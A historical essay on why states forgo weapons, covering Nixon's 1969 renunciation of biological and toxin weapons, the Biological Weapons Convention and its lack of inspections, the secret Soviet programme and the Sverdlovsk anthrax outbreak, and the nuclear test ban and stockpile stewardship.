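Some people thought the best reason to renounce biological weapons was that they would help other countries more than the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, toured Fort Detrick in 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls asking a colonel why the Army made anthrax. The colonel answered that it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a cheap strategic weapon was against American interests, since the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most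 countries could not. He knew Kissinger from Harvard and later wrote papers on the subject for him. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, also argued at a scientific symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power relative to other states.

Wright considers this a possibly decisive motive, and Tucker finds it plausible. Tucker adds that the renunciation misleadingly suggested to poorer countries that biological weapons had little military use. The official record supports this motive less than either suggests. The minutes of 18 November do not show anyone making the argument, although Kissinger had encountered it in Meselson's papers and may have seen no need to repeat it. If it did influence him, the United States renounced biological weapons partly because of their high value to others, which is different from giving up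 a weapon that nobody could use.

### Germs and gas

Laird's more immediate interest was in keeping chemical weapons, which he believed the United States needed for deterrence and was on the verge of losing. He told Kissinger by telephone on 17 November that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. At the council meeting the next day, he called it a trap to discuss chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones. Nixon agreed to separate the two, and the order he approved abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare". Laird was still reminding other departments of the change in December.

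The war in Vietnam gave Nixon another reason to limit his renunciation. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, which drew growing criticism at home and at the United Nations, and he exempted both. Wright reads this as a compromise with critics in which Nixon gave up the weapons of least military use and kept the ones he was using.

All these motives were probably at work, but the treatment of chemical weapons helps to distinguish them. If public revulsion had determined which weapon Nixon gave up, he would more likely have given up chemical weapons. Nerve gas had killed the sheep at Dugway, the hearings in Congress had concerned shipments of chemical munitions, and the protests over Vietnam were also about chemicals. Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but he kept the arsenal. He gave up the weapon his officials could find the least use for.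 Low value seems to explain his choice of weapon better than it explains the timing. Biological weapons had been slow, and nuclear weapons plentiful, for years before 1969, but no president acted until Congress and the public began to make the programme a political problem.

The programme's lack of a powerful owner also mattered. The Chemical Corps had no seat of its own at the council meeting, so its case depended on Wheeler, who represented all the services and had more valuable forces to defend. Kissinger remarked in October that the low priority of biological weapons was a form of tacit arms control, and that attention from senior officials could raise that priority. The Corps's weakness is hard to separate from the weapon's, because services neglect weapons they expect little from, and neglected programmes then produce less.

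### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, the poisons that some living things produce. A toxin does not reproduce and a victim cannot infect anyone else, so in its effects it resembles a chemical weapon. But at the time, the only way to make toxins of military interest in quantity was to grow the organisms that produce them. It was therefore unclear whether the president had given them up, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, to settle the question.

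Toxins are a useful test because they had almost no military value at the time, and nobody knew how valuable they might become. The United States held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and about 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, for research. McRae thought botulinum, the only lethal toxin then available as a weapon, was a poor choice for the military because vaccination and masks protected well against it. Vannoy admitted that the services had paid very little attention to toxins, and he wanted to keep studying them for that reason. He thought they might even prove to be the best weapon of their kind.

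The agencies gave Nixon three options. He could keep the right to make any toxin, keep it only for toxins that chemists could synthesise without living organisms, or renounce all toxins. Kissinger recommended the second option. He was not convinced that toxins would ever have much military use, but he argued that the government should not rule out a possibly useful weapon while research was at an early stage. He also feared that if the United States renounced toxins that it could make chemically, critics would ask why it kept its other chemical weapons.

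Kissinger's recommendation distinguished between toxins by how they were made, although the substance is the same either way. Howard Furnas of the arms control agency thought the distinction might stand up legally but would be hard to defend in public. Frank Shakespeare, head of the government's overseas information service, foresaw vast public relations problems and preferred to renounce everything. Kissinger expected critics to say that Nixon had made a grandstand play over biological weapons and was now producing something biologically. The memorandum recommending the middle course carries Nixon's initials, with "Option III" written above them in unidentified handwriting. The formal order of 20 February 1970 renounced toxins produced by either method.

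Meselson believes Nixon was protecting his reputation. He had written a paper on toxins for Kissinger that included a section on the president's authority and credibility, and he says Kissinger later told him this was the only part that mattered to Nixon. The account is second-hand, and Meselson, who can claim to have influenced the result, gave it more than fifty years later. But it fits the minutes, in which officials repeatedly discuss how each option would look. According to Statecraft, Kissinger also gave Meselson the impression that Nixon did not care much about toxins.

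The U.S. government gave up toxin weapons even though its own adviser, Kissinger, wanted to keep the option in case they became valuable. He accepted that they had little value at the time, so low value alone did not decide the matter. But it made the option easier to give up once keeping it had become embarrassing. If toxins had already been deployed with American forces in Europe, the government would probably have found a better public justification for keeping them.

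### A convention without inspectors

Britain had already introduced a draft treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The draft would forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile or use biological weapons in any circumstances and would require them to destroy existing stocks. It provided for no routine inspections and relied on the United Nations to investigate complaints. Kissinger told Nixon that nobody in the government wanted to accept the draft as it stood. Some officials feared that supporting it would weaken American objections to unverifiable provisions in other agreements.

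Concerns about verification were well founded. Vannoy told the Review Group that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether another country could produce biological weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger observed that only an obtrusive inspection could show whether a plant was making biological agents, and that it would be harder still to tell whether they were for attack or defence. He asked whether such inspections would bother the United States, and Spiers thought there would be complications.

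Unilateral renunciation offered a way around the problem. William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States was limiting itself to research anyway, and Pedersen added that the government could then support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought. If the United States would have no biological weapons either way, it gave up nothing by signing, and any restraint on others would be a gain. This argument is sound but incomplete, because having already disarmed without conditions, Washington had little left to offer in exchange for inspections, and in terms of the bargaining model, Moscow had little to lose by cheating.

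The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, and the conference remained deadlocked over this until the spring of 1971, when the Soviet Union submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. Wright suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have helped by signalling that the United States was willing to negotiate. The Soviet change came more than a year after the renunciation, so other causes may have mattered as much. Negotiators completed the Biological Weapons Convention in September 1971, and it opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

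The convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. The rule depends on purpose because the same organism can be used as a weapon or to make a vaccine. A state that keeps a dangerous culture can therefore say it is studying a defence, whether or not this is true. Nixon's order to his own researchers had the same weakness, which Wright describes as testing the motive for research instead of what it produces.

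The convention created no inspectorate and gives its parties no regular way to tell these states apart. A party that suspects a violation may consult the others or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A party may also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet government opposed foreign inspections on its territory, and the United States had little reason to delay the convention by insisting on them. A hidden Soviet stockpile would have added to the danger American cities already faced from Soviet missiles, and the United States could have responded to its use with nuclear weapons.

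In his 1969 statement Nixon had promised that the intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programmes carefully and that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise. A talking paper for Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, written the day before the council met, described knowledge of Soviet chemical and biological capabilities as very limited. Since the government could not rely on detecting the weapons, its confidence must have come mainly from its low opinion of them.

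The convention entered into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was a party to it but was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency, had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without a ban, new developments in the biological sciences might lead to secretive military competition. He argued for ratifying the treaty because biology might produce more useful weapons, but that possibility was also a reason to inspect laboratories.

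## Biological weapons after 1975: secret violation and renewed military promise

In the late 1960s, many Soviet generals had as low an opinion of biological weapons as their American counterparts did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that most of the Defence Ministry's highest officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons far surpassed chemical and biological ones. Some complained that the biological programme, which dated from 1928, was not solving any problems. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics until 1964. Yet while the United States was destroying its stocks, Soviet leaders decided to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

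### A bet on molecular biology

The scientist who did most to change their minds was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist and ambitious Communist Party member. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Zilinskas thinks he feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West and saw military money as the quickest remedy. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said Ovchinnikov had sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read it but had heard about it from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a 1938 memorandum that had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons.

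Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov needed to answer colleagues who preferred nuclear weapons, and he could argue that genetic engineering might produce strains better suited to war than any found in nature. In 1971 a secret order gave military biotechnology high priority and created an organisation, Biopreparat, to pursue it.

The government was acting on a forecast. One of Ovchinnikov's colleagues dated the era of genetic engineering from American experiments of 1972 and 1973, after the order. The forecast also came before the treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972. Moscow had therefore already decided to break the ban when it joined, rather than giving up the weapon and returning to it when its value rose.

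*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to Congress, describes a network of 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran part of the network. Biopreparat, which ran the rest, passed for a civilian body but answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production and together could have begun making agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order.

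The new biology changed the arsenal less than its promoters had hoped. Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of genetically unmodified strains.

The purpose of the weapons is also unclear. The former Biopreparat scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had never seen the war plans and could offer only informed guesses. Some thought commanders would use the weapons after a nuclear exchange, so that the United States would recover more slowly than the Soviet Union. In a more limited war, germs might disable the defenders of a port or airfield and leave it intact for advancing Soviet troops. Many of the scientists named China as the target, because of its huge population.

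In each of these roles, a biological weapon would have done something that a nuclear weapon did badly or not at all, so nuclear weapons may have been a less complete substitute than American officials had assumed in 1969. But Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. An attack on American survivors was therefore mostly theoretical, although Europe and China were within range.

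### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had treated the outbreak visited the United States and described 96 cases and 64 deaths, attributing every death to intestinal anthrax. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger, heard their account, and he and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

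Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports what they learned on visits in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families. They checked the list against gravestones and pathologists' notes, and interviewed survivors and victims' relatives. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

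The investigators then mapped where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could place, 60 had worked, lived or attended classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Five who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, which began on Monday, 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the local airport showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of 2 April and hardly at all during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

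Meselson and colleagues concluded that the facility had released anthrax spores on 2 April 1979, because bad meat could not explain why the victims were downwind of it. But the researchers could not establish what the facility had been doing. Officers there said that they had been developing a better vaccine at the time, which the convention allows, and that they knew of no escape. Because the convention's rule depends on purpose, even a proven leak from a military laboratory did not quite establish a violation.

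The outbreak also revealed nothing about the new biology. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced the bacterium from two victims' tissue. They found a strain consistent with natural ones from Russia and no sign of genetic engineering.

### What Moscow admitted

Only insiders could provide evidence of the programme's purpose. Pasechnik, who directed one of the major institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked the Soviet Union to end the programme, and they pressed it to do so up to fifteen times over the next sixteen months. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. They also show that from November 1986 the leadership was discussing a plan to destroy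 the stockpiles and keep everything else, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence while preserving the ability to start again.

In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention and promised to abolish it. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin, who had been party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the deaths there that year. In September Russia agreed to give American and British officials access to its military biological sites, but negotiations over the details dragged on until 1996 and then stopped. Western aid programmes opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities and helped convert them to civilian work, but three Defence Ministry laboratories stayed closed. Since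 Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### Why Moscow cheated

Zilinskas writes that the Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain classified. Leitenberg has seen Central Committee papers, but they date from 1986 to 1992. They show that the leadership knew about the programme and lied about it. Accounts of why the programme began rest mostly on interviews.

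One possible motive is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon's renunciation was a hoax. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. KGB officers later told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still at work, although some of the scientists took this for crude propaganda.

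The leading historians of the programme have described the effect of this deception differently. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history as saying that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the false reports enlarged one project within a programme that Moscow wanted anyway. Leitenberg relied partly on the absence of any reference to the deception in the Central Committee papers, but those were written fifteen years after the decision and are poor evidence of its causes. Stronger evidence is that Soviet intelligence apparently never located a secret American programme in the following two decades, yet the Soviet one continued.

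There is better evidence that hopes for molecular biology influenced the Soviet leadership. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. The current director of his old institute has also credited him with persuading the leadership, though he calls the subject "biosecurity" and presents it as defence. Ovchinnikov may have cared little about the weapons. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that the remark is genuine. If it is, Ovchinnikov may have exaggerated the promise of biological weapons because he mainly wanted laboratories.

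The evidence that weak monitoring encouraged Soviet leaders to violate the convention is circumstantial. Zilinskas lists a high probability of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision, but no available document shows the leaders weighing the risk of discovery. Their conduct fits the bargaining model reasonably well, since the chance of detection was low and the convention gave them few benefits to lose if they were caught. Secrecy did have a military drawback, because a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. This suggests that the generals either valued surprise more than deterrence or never intended the weapons as a deterrent.

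### Why Washington did not follow

The US government first formally reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. By then American scientists led the world in genetic engineering. The United States still never returned to biological weapons, so suspected cheating and a more promising weapon were not enough to end its restraint.

The reasoning of 1969 probably still applied. Officials had decided then that biological weapons acted too slowly for retaliation, and a Soviet stockpile did not change that. The stockpile made vaccines and detectors more valuable, and the convention permits both. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. The argument that biological weapons would help poorer countries more than the United States was, if anything, stronger, because new techniques could spread to those countries too.

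But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so having a substitute cannot by itself explain why the two governments chose differently. Their politics also differed. Leonid Brezhnev took little interest in military matters and left decisions about weapons largely to the Defence Ministry, so Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had to persuade only a few people, in secret. An American advocate would have had to get money from Congress for a weapon that a president had publicly renounced, after the Army had destroyed its stocks and the government had converted its facilities. Restarting the programme would also have meant leaving the treaty or breaking it in a country where secrets often leak.

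American conduct is the best evidence from this case that a country can continue to forgo a weapon as it becomes more promising. The evidence would be stronger if American officials had clearly wanted the weapon back, but they may have concluded that genetic engineering had added little to what the United States could already do.

### The protocol and the defensive research of 2001

Yeltsin's admission showed how little the convention could do about a determined violator, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and provided for investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits would fail to catch violators and would put the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies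 at risk. In December the administration proposed ending the negotiations, and the conference reviewing the convention adjourned without agreement.

Both objections had some merit. An inspector might see much of a laboratory without learning its purpose, which is a severe form of the transparency-security trade-off. Rejecting the protocol also helped the US government keep its own projects secret. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, and that another planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made. Officials told the newspaper that keeping such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

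The administration said the projects were defensive, since the country had to understand a threat in order to protect itself. Neither the bomb nor the factory contained live agents. Critics replied that the convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not the devices for delivering them. The text bans delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so the United States argued that a bomb built only for a test had no hostile purpose. Even government lawyers had disagreed about this. The dispute stemmed partly from the negotiations of 1971, when, according to Leitenberg, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped the British draft's ban on research.

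The American reading may well be correct in law, but it is hard to see how anyone could monitor it, because any state could describe the same work in the same way. The United States has the same difficulty with other countries. In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) says it has trouble distinguishing some permitted Iranian research on public health and biodefence from work the convention would prohibit.

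### The convention in 2026

The same report accuses Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the convention. It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and it cites continuing renovations at a military virus institute north-east of Moscow. It raises less definite concerns about China and Iran. These are the judgements of one government, which publishes only part of its evidence, and new buildings at a closed laboratory could serve either defence or attack. Arms Control Today (2005) reported a very similar American finding about Russia twenty years earlier.

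Official concern about artificial intelligence is growing. The State Department judges that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but does not estimate how much they would help. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, includes AI-enabled risks among the threats a stronger convention would have to cover. If AI tools make weapons development quicker or cheaper, they will increase the temptation to cheat, and a treaty without inspectors can do little to offset that.

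Most states have apparently not taken the opportunity to cheat. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) is part of the analyst Richard Guthrie's long series of eyewitness reports on the convention's meetings. In another report from the same month, CBW Events calls it an underlying success that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention may deserve some, but the selection effect applies here too, since many members probably never wanted the weapons.

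Talks on verification resumed only after a conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on most of a draft text, with only five working days of negotiation left in December. The text would create a body to review scientific developments and an arrangement to support international cooperation. Its passages on verification mainly settle what future discussions might cover, so the convention would still have no inspectors even if delegates reached agreement in December.

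The final session began on 7 December with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. He warned that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). In August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, had told delegates that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, in his August report for CBW Events, thought the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

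## Nuclear test bans: simulation as a replacement for explosions

A nuclear test ban requires much less of its parties than the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states promised to give up the weapon itself. Parties to a test ban may keep all their warheads and build more. They give up only further test explosions and what they would have learned from them. An arsenal can therefore keep its full value while the value of another test falls almost to zero.

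A government that stops designing new warheads loses most of its reason to test. According to *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, a late-1990s article from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports a ban, the United States typically used about six explosions to develop each new model of warhead, and France reportedly used about 22. Engineers had always done most maintenance on existing warheads without explosions.

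### The treaty of 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had been trying since 1958 to ban all tests, partly because of public alarm about radioactive fallout. *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Bunn, Drell and colleagues, 2000), a collection of essays by supporters of a complete ban, describes how the talks stalled over inspections. In August 1958 a conference of experts concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring stations could verify a ban. American studies then suggested that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern, a method known as decoupling. The United States and Britain wanted 20 on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

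Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed this obstacle, because debris from an open-air explosion drifts across borders and can be detected without inspectors. It also let weapon designers replace open-air tests with underground ones. Roughly two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on condition that underground testing continued vigorously.

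The treaty ended most fallout but hardly slowed the development of warheads. It also took away much of the public pressure for a complete ban, as Bunn and colleagues note with some irony. Not until 1974 did Washington and Moscow agree to limit underground tests, and then only to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.)

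### The moratorium of 1992

A complete ban became possible only when governments were willing to give up underground tests as well. On 5 October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to Soviet testing. President George H. W. Bush had decided not to test new warhead designs, because relations with Moscow had improved and both sides had already agreed to cuts. Congress went further in September 1992, when the Senate voted 55 to 40 and the House 224 to 151 to stop testing for nine months and then allow only five tests a year, mainly for safety and reliability. The law banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush signed it reluctantly on 2 October 1992, nine days after what is still the last American nuclear explosion.

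Congress stopped nuclear tests in 1992, before anyone had built a replacement for them, so the replacement cannot explain the moratorium. The value of testing had already fallen because the United States had stopped developing new warheads, but it had stopped partly because the Cold War was over. This is one of the cases in which a weapon's value and political relations changed together, and the record of 1992 gives no way to separate their effects.

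President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva the following January. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later recalled that he and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were apprehensive about a treaty that did not allow very small tests.

### What small tests would have added

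A modern warhead works in stages. In the first stage, the primary, chemical explosive crushes a shell of plutonium until a fission chain reaction starts. The reaction heats hydrogen gas inside the shell until the gas fuses, which releases neutrons that greatly increase the fission. Designers call this boosting. The primary then ignites the secondary, a much more powerful thermonuclear stage that may fail if boosting falls short.

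JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on defence, studied what small nuclear tests could show about ageing US warheads. Its summary, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 3 August 1995), concluded that the government could already have high confidence in its warheads because it had 50 years of experience and data from more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. The value of further tests depended on their size.

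| Yield of the test | What designers could study | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether a warhead is safe if its chemical explosive goes off by accident at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Fission before boosting starts | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| About 500 tons | Whether the gas ignites and starts to burn | Some value, but only if the tests go on indefinitely |
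| More than about 10 kilotons | The full primary and ignition of the secondary | Possibly necessary to certify a repair to a very serious defect, which the panel did not expect |

The case for small tests was strongest for yields of about 500 tons. After replacing an ageing part of a primary, engineers could use such a test to check that the gas in the rebuilt device ignited, and then estimate whether it would boost fully. But a treaty that allowed these tests for only a few years would end them before most of the rebuilding took place, and allowing them permanently would mean the ban was no longer comprehensive. The panel also knew that engineers could gain confidence more cheaply by widening a primary's performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield it might produce and the lowest yield it needs, for example by replacing the gas more often.

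All this depended on the panel's explicit assumption that the United States would continue to develop no new designs. Drell and colleagues had found only that another small test was worth little to a country with a very large record of tests and no plans for new warheads.

Perry said in July 2000 that he and Shalikashvili had stopped insisting on small tests because the laboratory directors convinced them that such tests would add little confidence. He was speaking five years later and supported the treaty, but his account is credible because the Pentagon had initially wanted the tests and changed its position after asking for expert advice.

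### Clinton's decision and its conditions

On 11 August 1995, a week after the release of the JASON summary, Clinton announced that the United States would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He attached six safeguards. The government would run a programme to keep its warheads safe and reliable, maintain modern laboratories that could attract good scientists, and stay able to resume testing. It would improve its monitoring of other countries' tests and its intelligence on their nuclear programmes. If officials could no longer certify a warhead type critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

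The Pentagon had wanted a firmer safeguard than a right to withdraw, because it doubted that a future president would have the political courage to withdraw. It asked that the laboratory directors report every year on whether they could still certify the stockpile. Perry believed that no president could ignore a refusal to certify it.

The test ban also helped the United States secure a permanent limit on the number of nuclear states. In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return the nuclear powers accepted several commitments, and a test ban by the end of 1996 was the only one with a deadline. The United States gave up little by ending tests that had low marginal value, but that was only part of its reason for agreeing to the ban.

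The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three, and Clinton signed it two weeks later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he used the pen John F. Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first and nine still have not.

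### How stockpile stewardship works

Stockpile stewardship is the American programme that maintains warheads without nuclear explosions, and much of it is inspection. In the late 1990s engineers recalled 11 warheads of each type every year, X-rayed them, took them apart and tested the pieces. A typical warhead has some 4,000 parts, and engineers can test nearly all of them directly. They had always replaced batteries and tritium containers on a schedule, but under a test ban they have to assume that every part will eventually wear out.

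The exception is the nuclear core, which nobody can test fully without a nuclear explosion, so scientists study it indirectly. They can detonate a model of the primary with a harmless metal in place of the plutonium and X-ray the implosion from more than one angle. They can also use real plutonium in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. Each fission releases about three neutrons, but in these subcritical experiments, on average, fewer than one of them splits another atom, so the reaction dies out. When American scientists carried out two such experiments in Nevada in 1997, instruments able to detect a nuclear release equal to less than a milligram of high explosive detected none. Powerful lasers reproduce some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion on a tiny scale.

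Computer simulation combines these partial results. Programs calculate how a warhead would behave as its parts age, and scientists check the programs against the records of past explosions. The simulations that replace new tests therefore still depend on data from past ones. They are most trustworthy for designs similar to those already exploded, because the data does not cover radically new designs.

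In 1997 the Energy Department expected to spend an average of $4.5 billion a year on the programme over the next five years. For fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs it, about $19 billion for all its weapons work. Prices had roughly doubled in between, and the 2024 figure also covers modernised warheads and new factories, so only part of it is the cost of doing without tests.

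### The price of consent

Critics suspected from the start that some of this money was a payoff to the weapons laboratories. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, the anti-nuclear activist Greg Mello (1995) pointed out that an earlier JASON study endorsing the programme described "compensation" for the loss of underground tests as the programme's basic principle. But the passages he quotes are about making up for lost data with better instruments and computers, which is a technical aim rather than a payoff.

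Mello's stronger complaint is that the Energy Department had not asked JASON which of the planned facilities were necessary, or whether a cheaper programme would do. He thought a small staff, regular inspections and a modest ability to rebuild warheads would be enough. The Arms Control Association's article partly supports his view. It describes much of the planned laser facility's weapons work as a way to keep experts employed and ready in case the treaty collapsed, and warns that glamorous new machines could draw people and money away from routine maintenance. Mello also quotes a September 1994 Pentagon briefing that required the laboratories to remain able to design and certify new warheads, which goes well beyond maintaining old ones.

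The programme had an open political purpose. According to a footnote in the white paper by Bunn and colleagues, people in the middle of the debate tended to think that stewardship, with steady funding, was scientifically sufficient and also politically necessary to win over Congress and defence officials. Perry thought the treaty would be doomed in the Senate if he and Shalikashvili opposed it. The programme was probably both a real substitute for testing and a concession needed to win consent. Inspecting and rebuilding warheads replaced part of what tests had provided, while the most expensive facilities did more to keep scientists and their supporters on board.

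When Nixon decided that the United States could do without biological weapons, it already had nuclear ones. Washington had to fund the stewardship programme as a substitute for nuclear tests after it had stopped testing. A government can therefore lower the value of something it plans to give up by developing a substitute, and might do the same with large AI training runs if good substitutes were possible. Relying on stewardship also makes the remaining value of tests harder to judge, because the laboratory directors who certify that the warheads work without tests depend on the programme for their budgets. They have reason to report that simulation is succeeding but still needs at least as much money.

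### France and China test before stopping

France was less ready to stop testing. In 1995 President Jacques Chirac ended France's three-year moratorium and ordered a final series of tests. Despite worldwide protests, France set off six explosions in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. French officials said they needed the results to certify a new warhead and support a simulation programme. After the tests, France closed its test sites and signed the treaty. It later built an X-ray machine, supercomputers and a giant laser near Bordeaux for the simulation programme.

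In August 1995, a few weeks before its test series began, France had joined the United States in supporting a ban on explosions of every size. Chirac could reasonably support the ban and still carry out the tests, because a few more tests would make later ones unnecessary. This made them valuable enough to France to justify a diplomatic crisis, even though the value of further testing would fall once they were done.

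China behaved similarly. It had conducted only 45 known tests since 1964, and it continued testing until July 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature. In Geneva it had also argued for a right to set off nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but it dropped that demand in June. Neither country would have accepted so much criticism for a few more explosions if testing had been equally worthless to everyone by the mid-1990s.

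### A frozen American lead

An alternative explanation is that the United States wanted a ban because testing was still valuable to other countries. One more test would have added about 0.1 percent to the American total of more than 1,000, but more than 2 percent to China's 45. The comparison is crude, since some tests yield much more information than others, but it gives a sense of how much more China gave up than the United States did.

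Bunn and colleagues argue openly that a ban would preserve American technological superiority. They list improvements that other countries would find hard to make without tests, including slimmer warheads and more yield for a given weight. The selection effect fits this account too, since the United States chose a limit it could keep more easily than its rivals could. India, which had tested once, in 1974, refused to sign. It objected publicly that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, but it also had more to learn from testing than any of the five established nuclear powers. It tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

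Supporters of the treaty made the argument about an American lead mainly when trying to persuade sceptical senators, so it is weak evidence of why Clinton signed. Perry listed non-proliferation and relations with Russia and China among the benefits, but his conditions concerned whether American warheads would keep working. The two explanations are compatible, since the United States could freeze its lead while giving up little only because it no longer needed tests.

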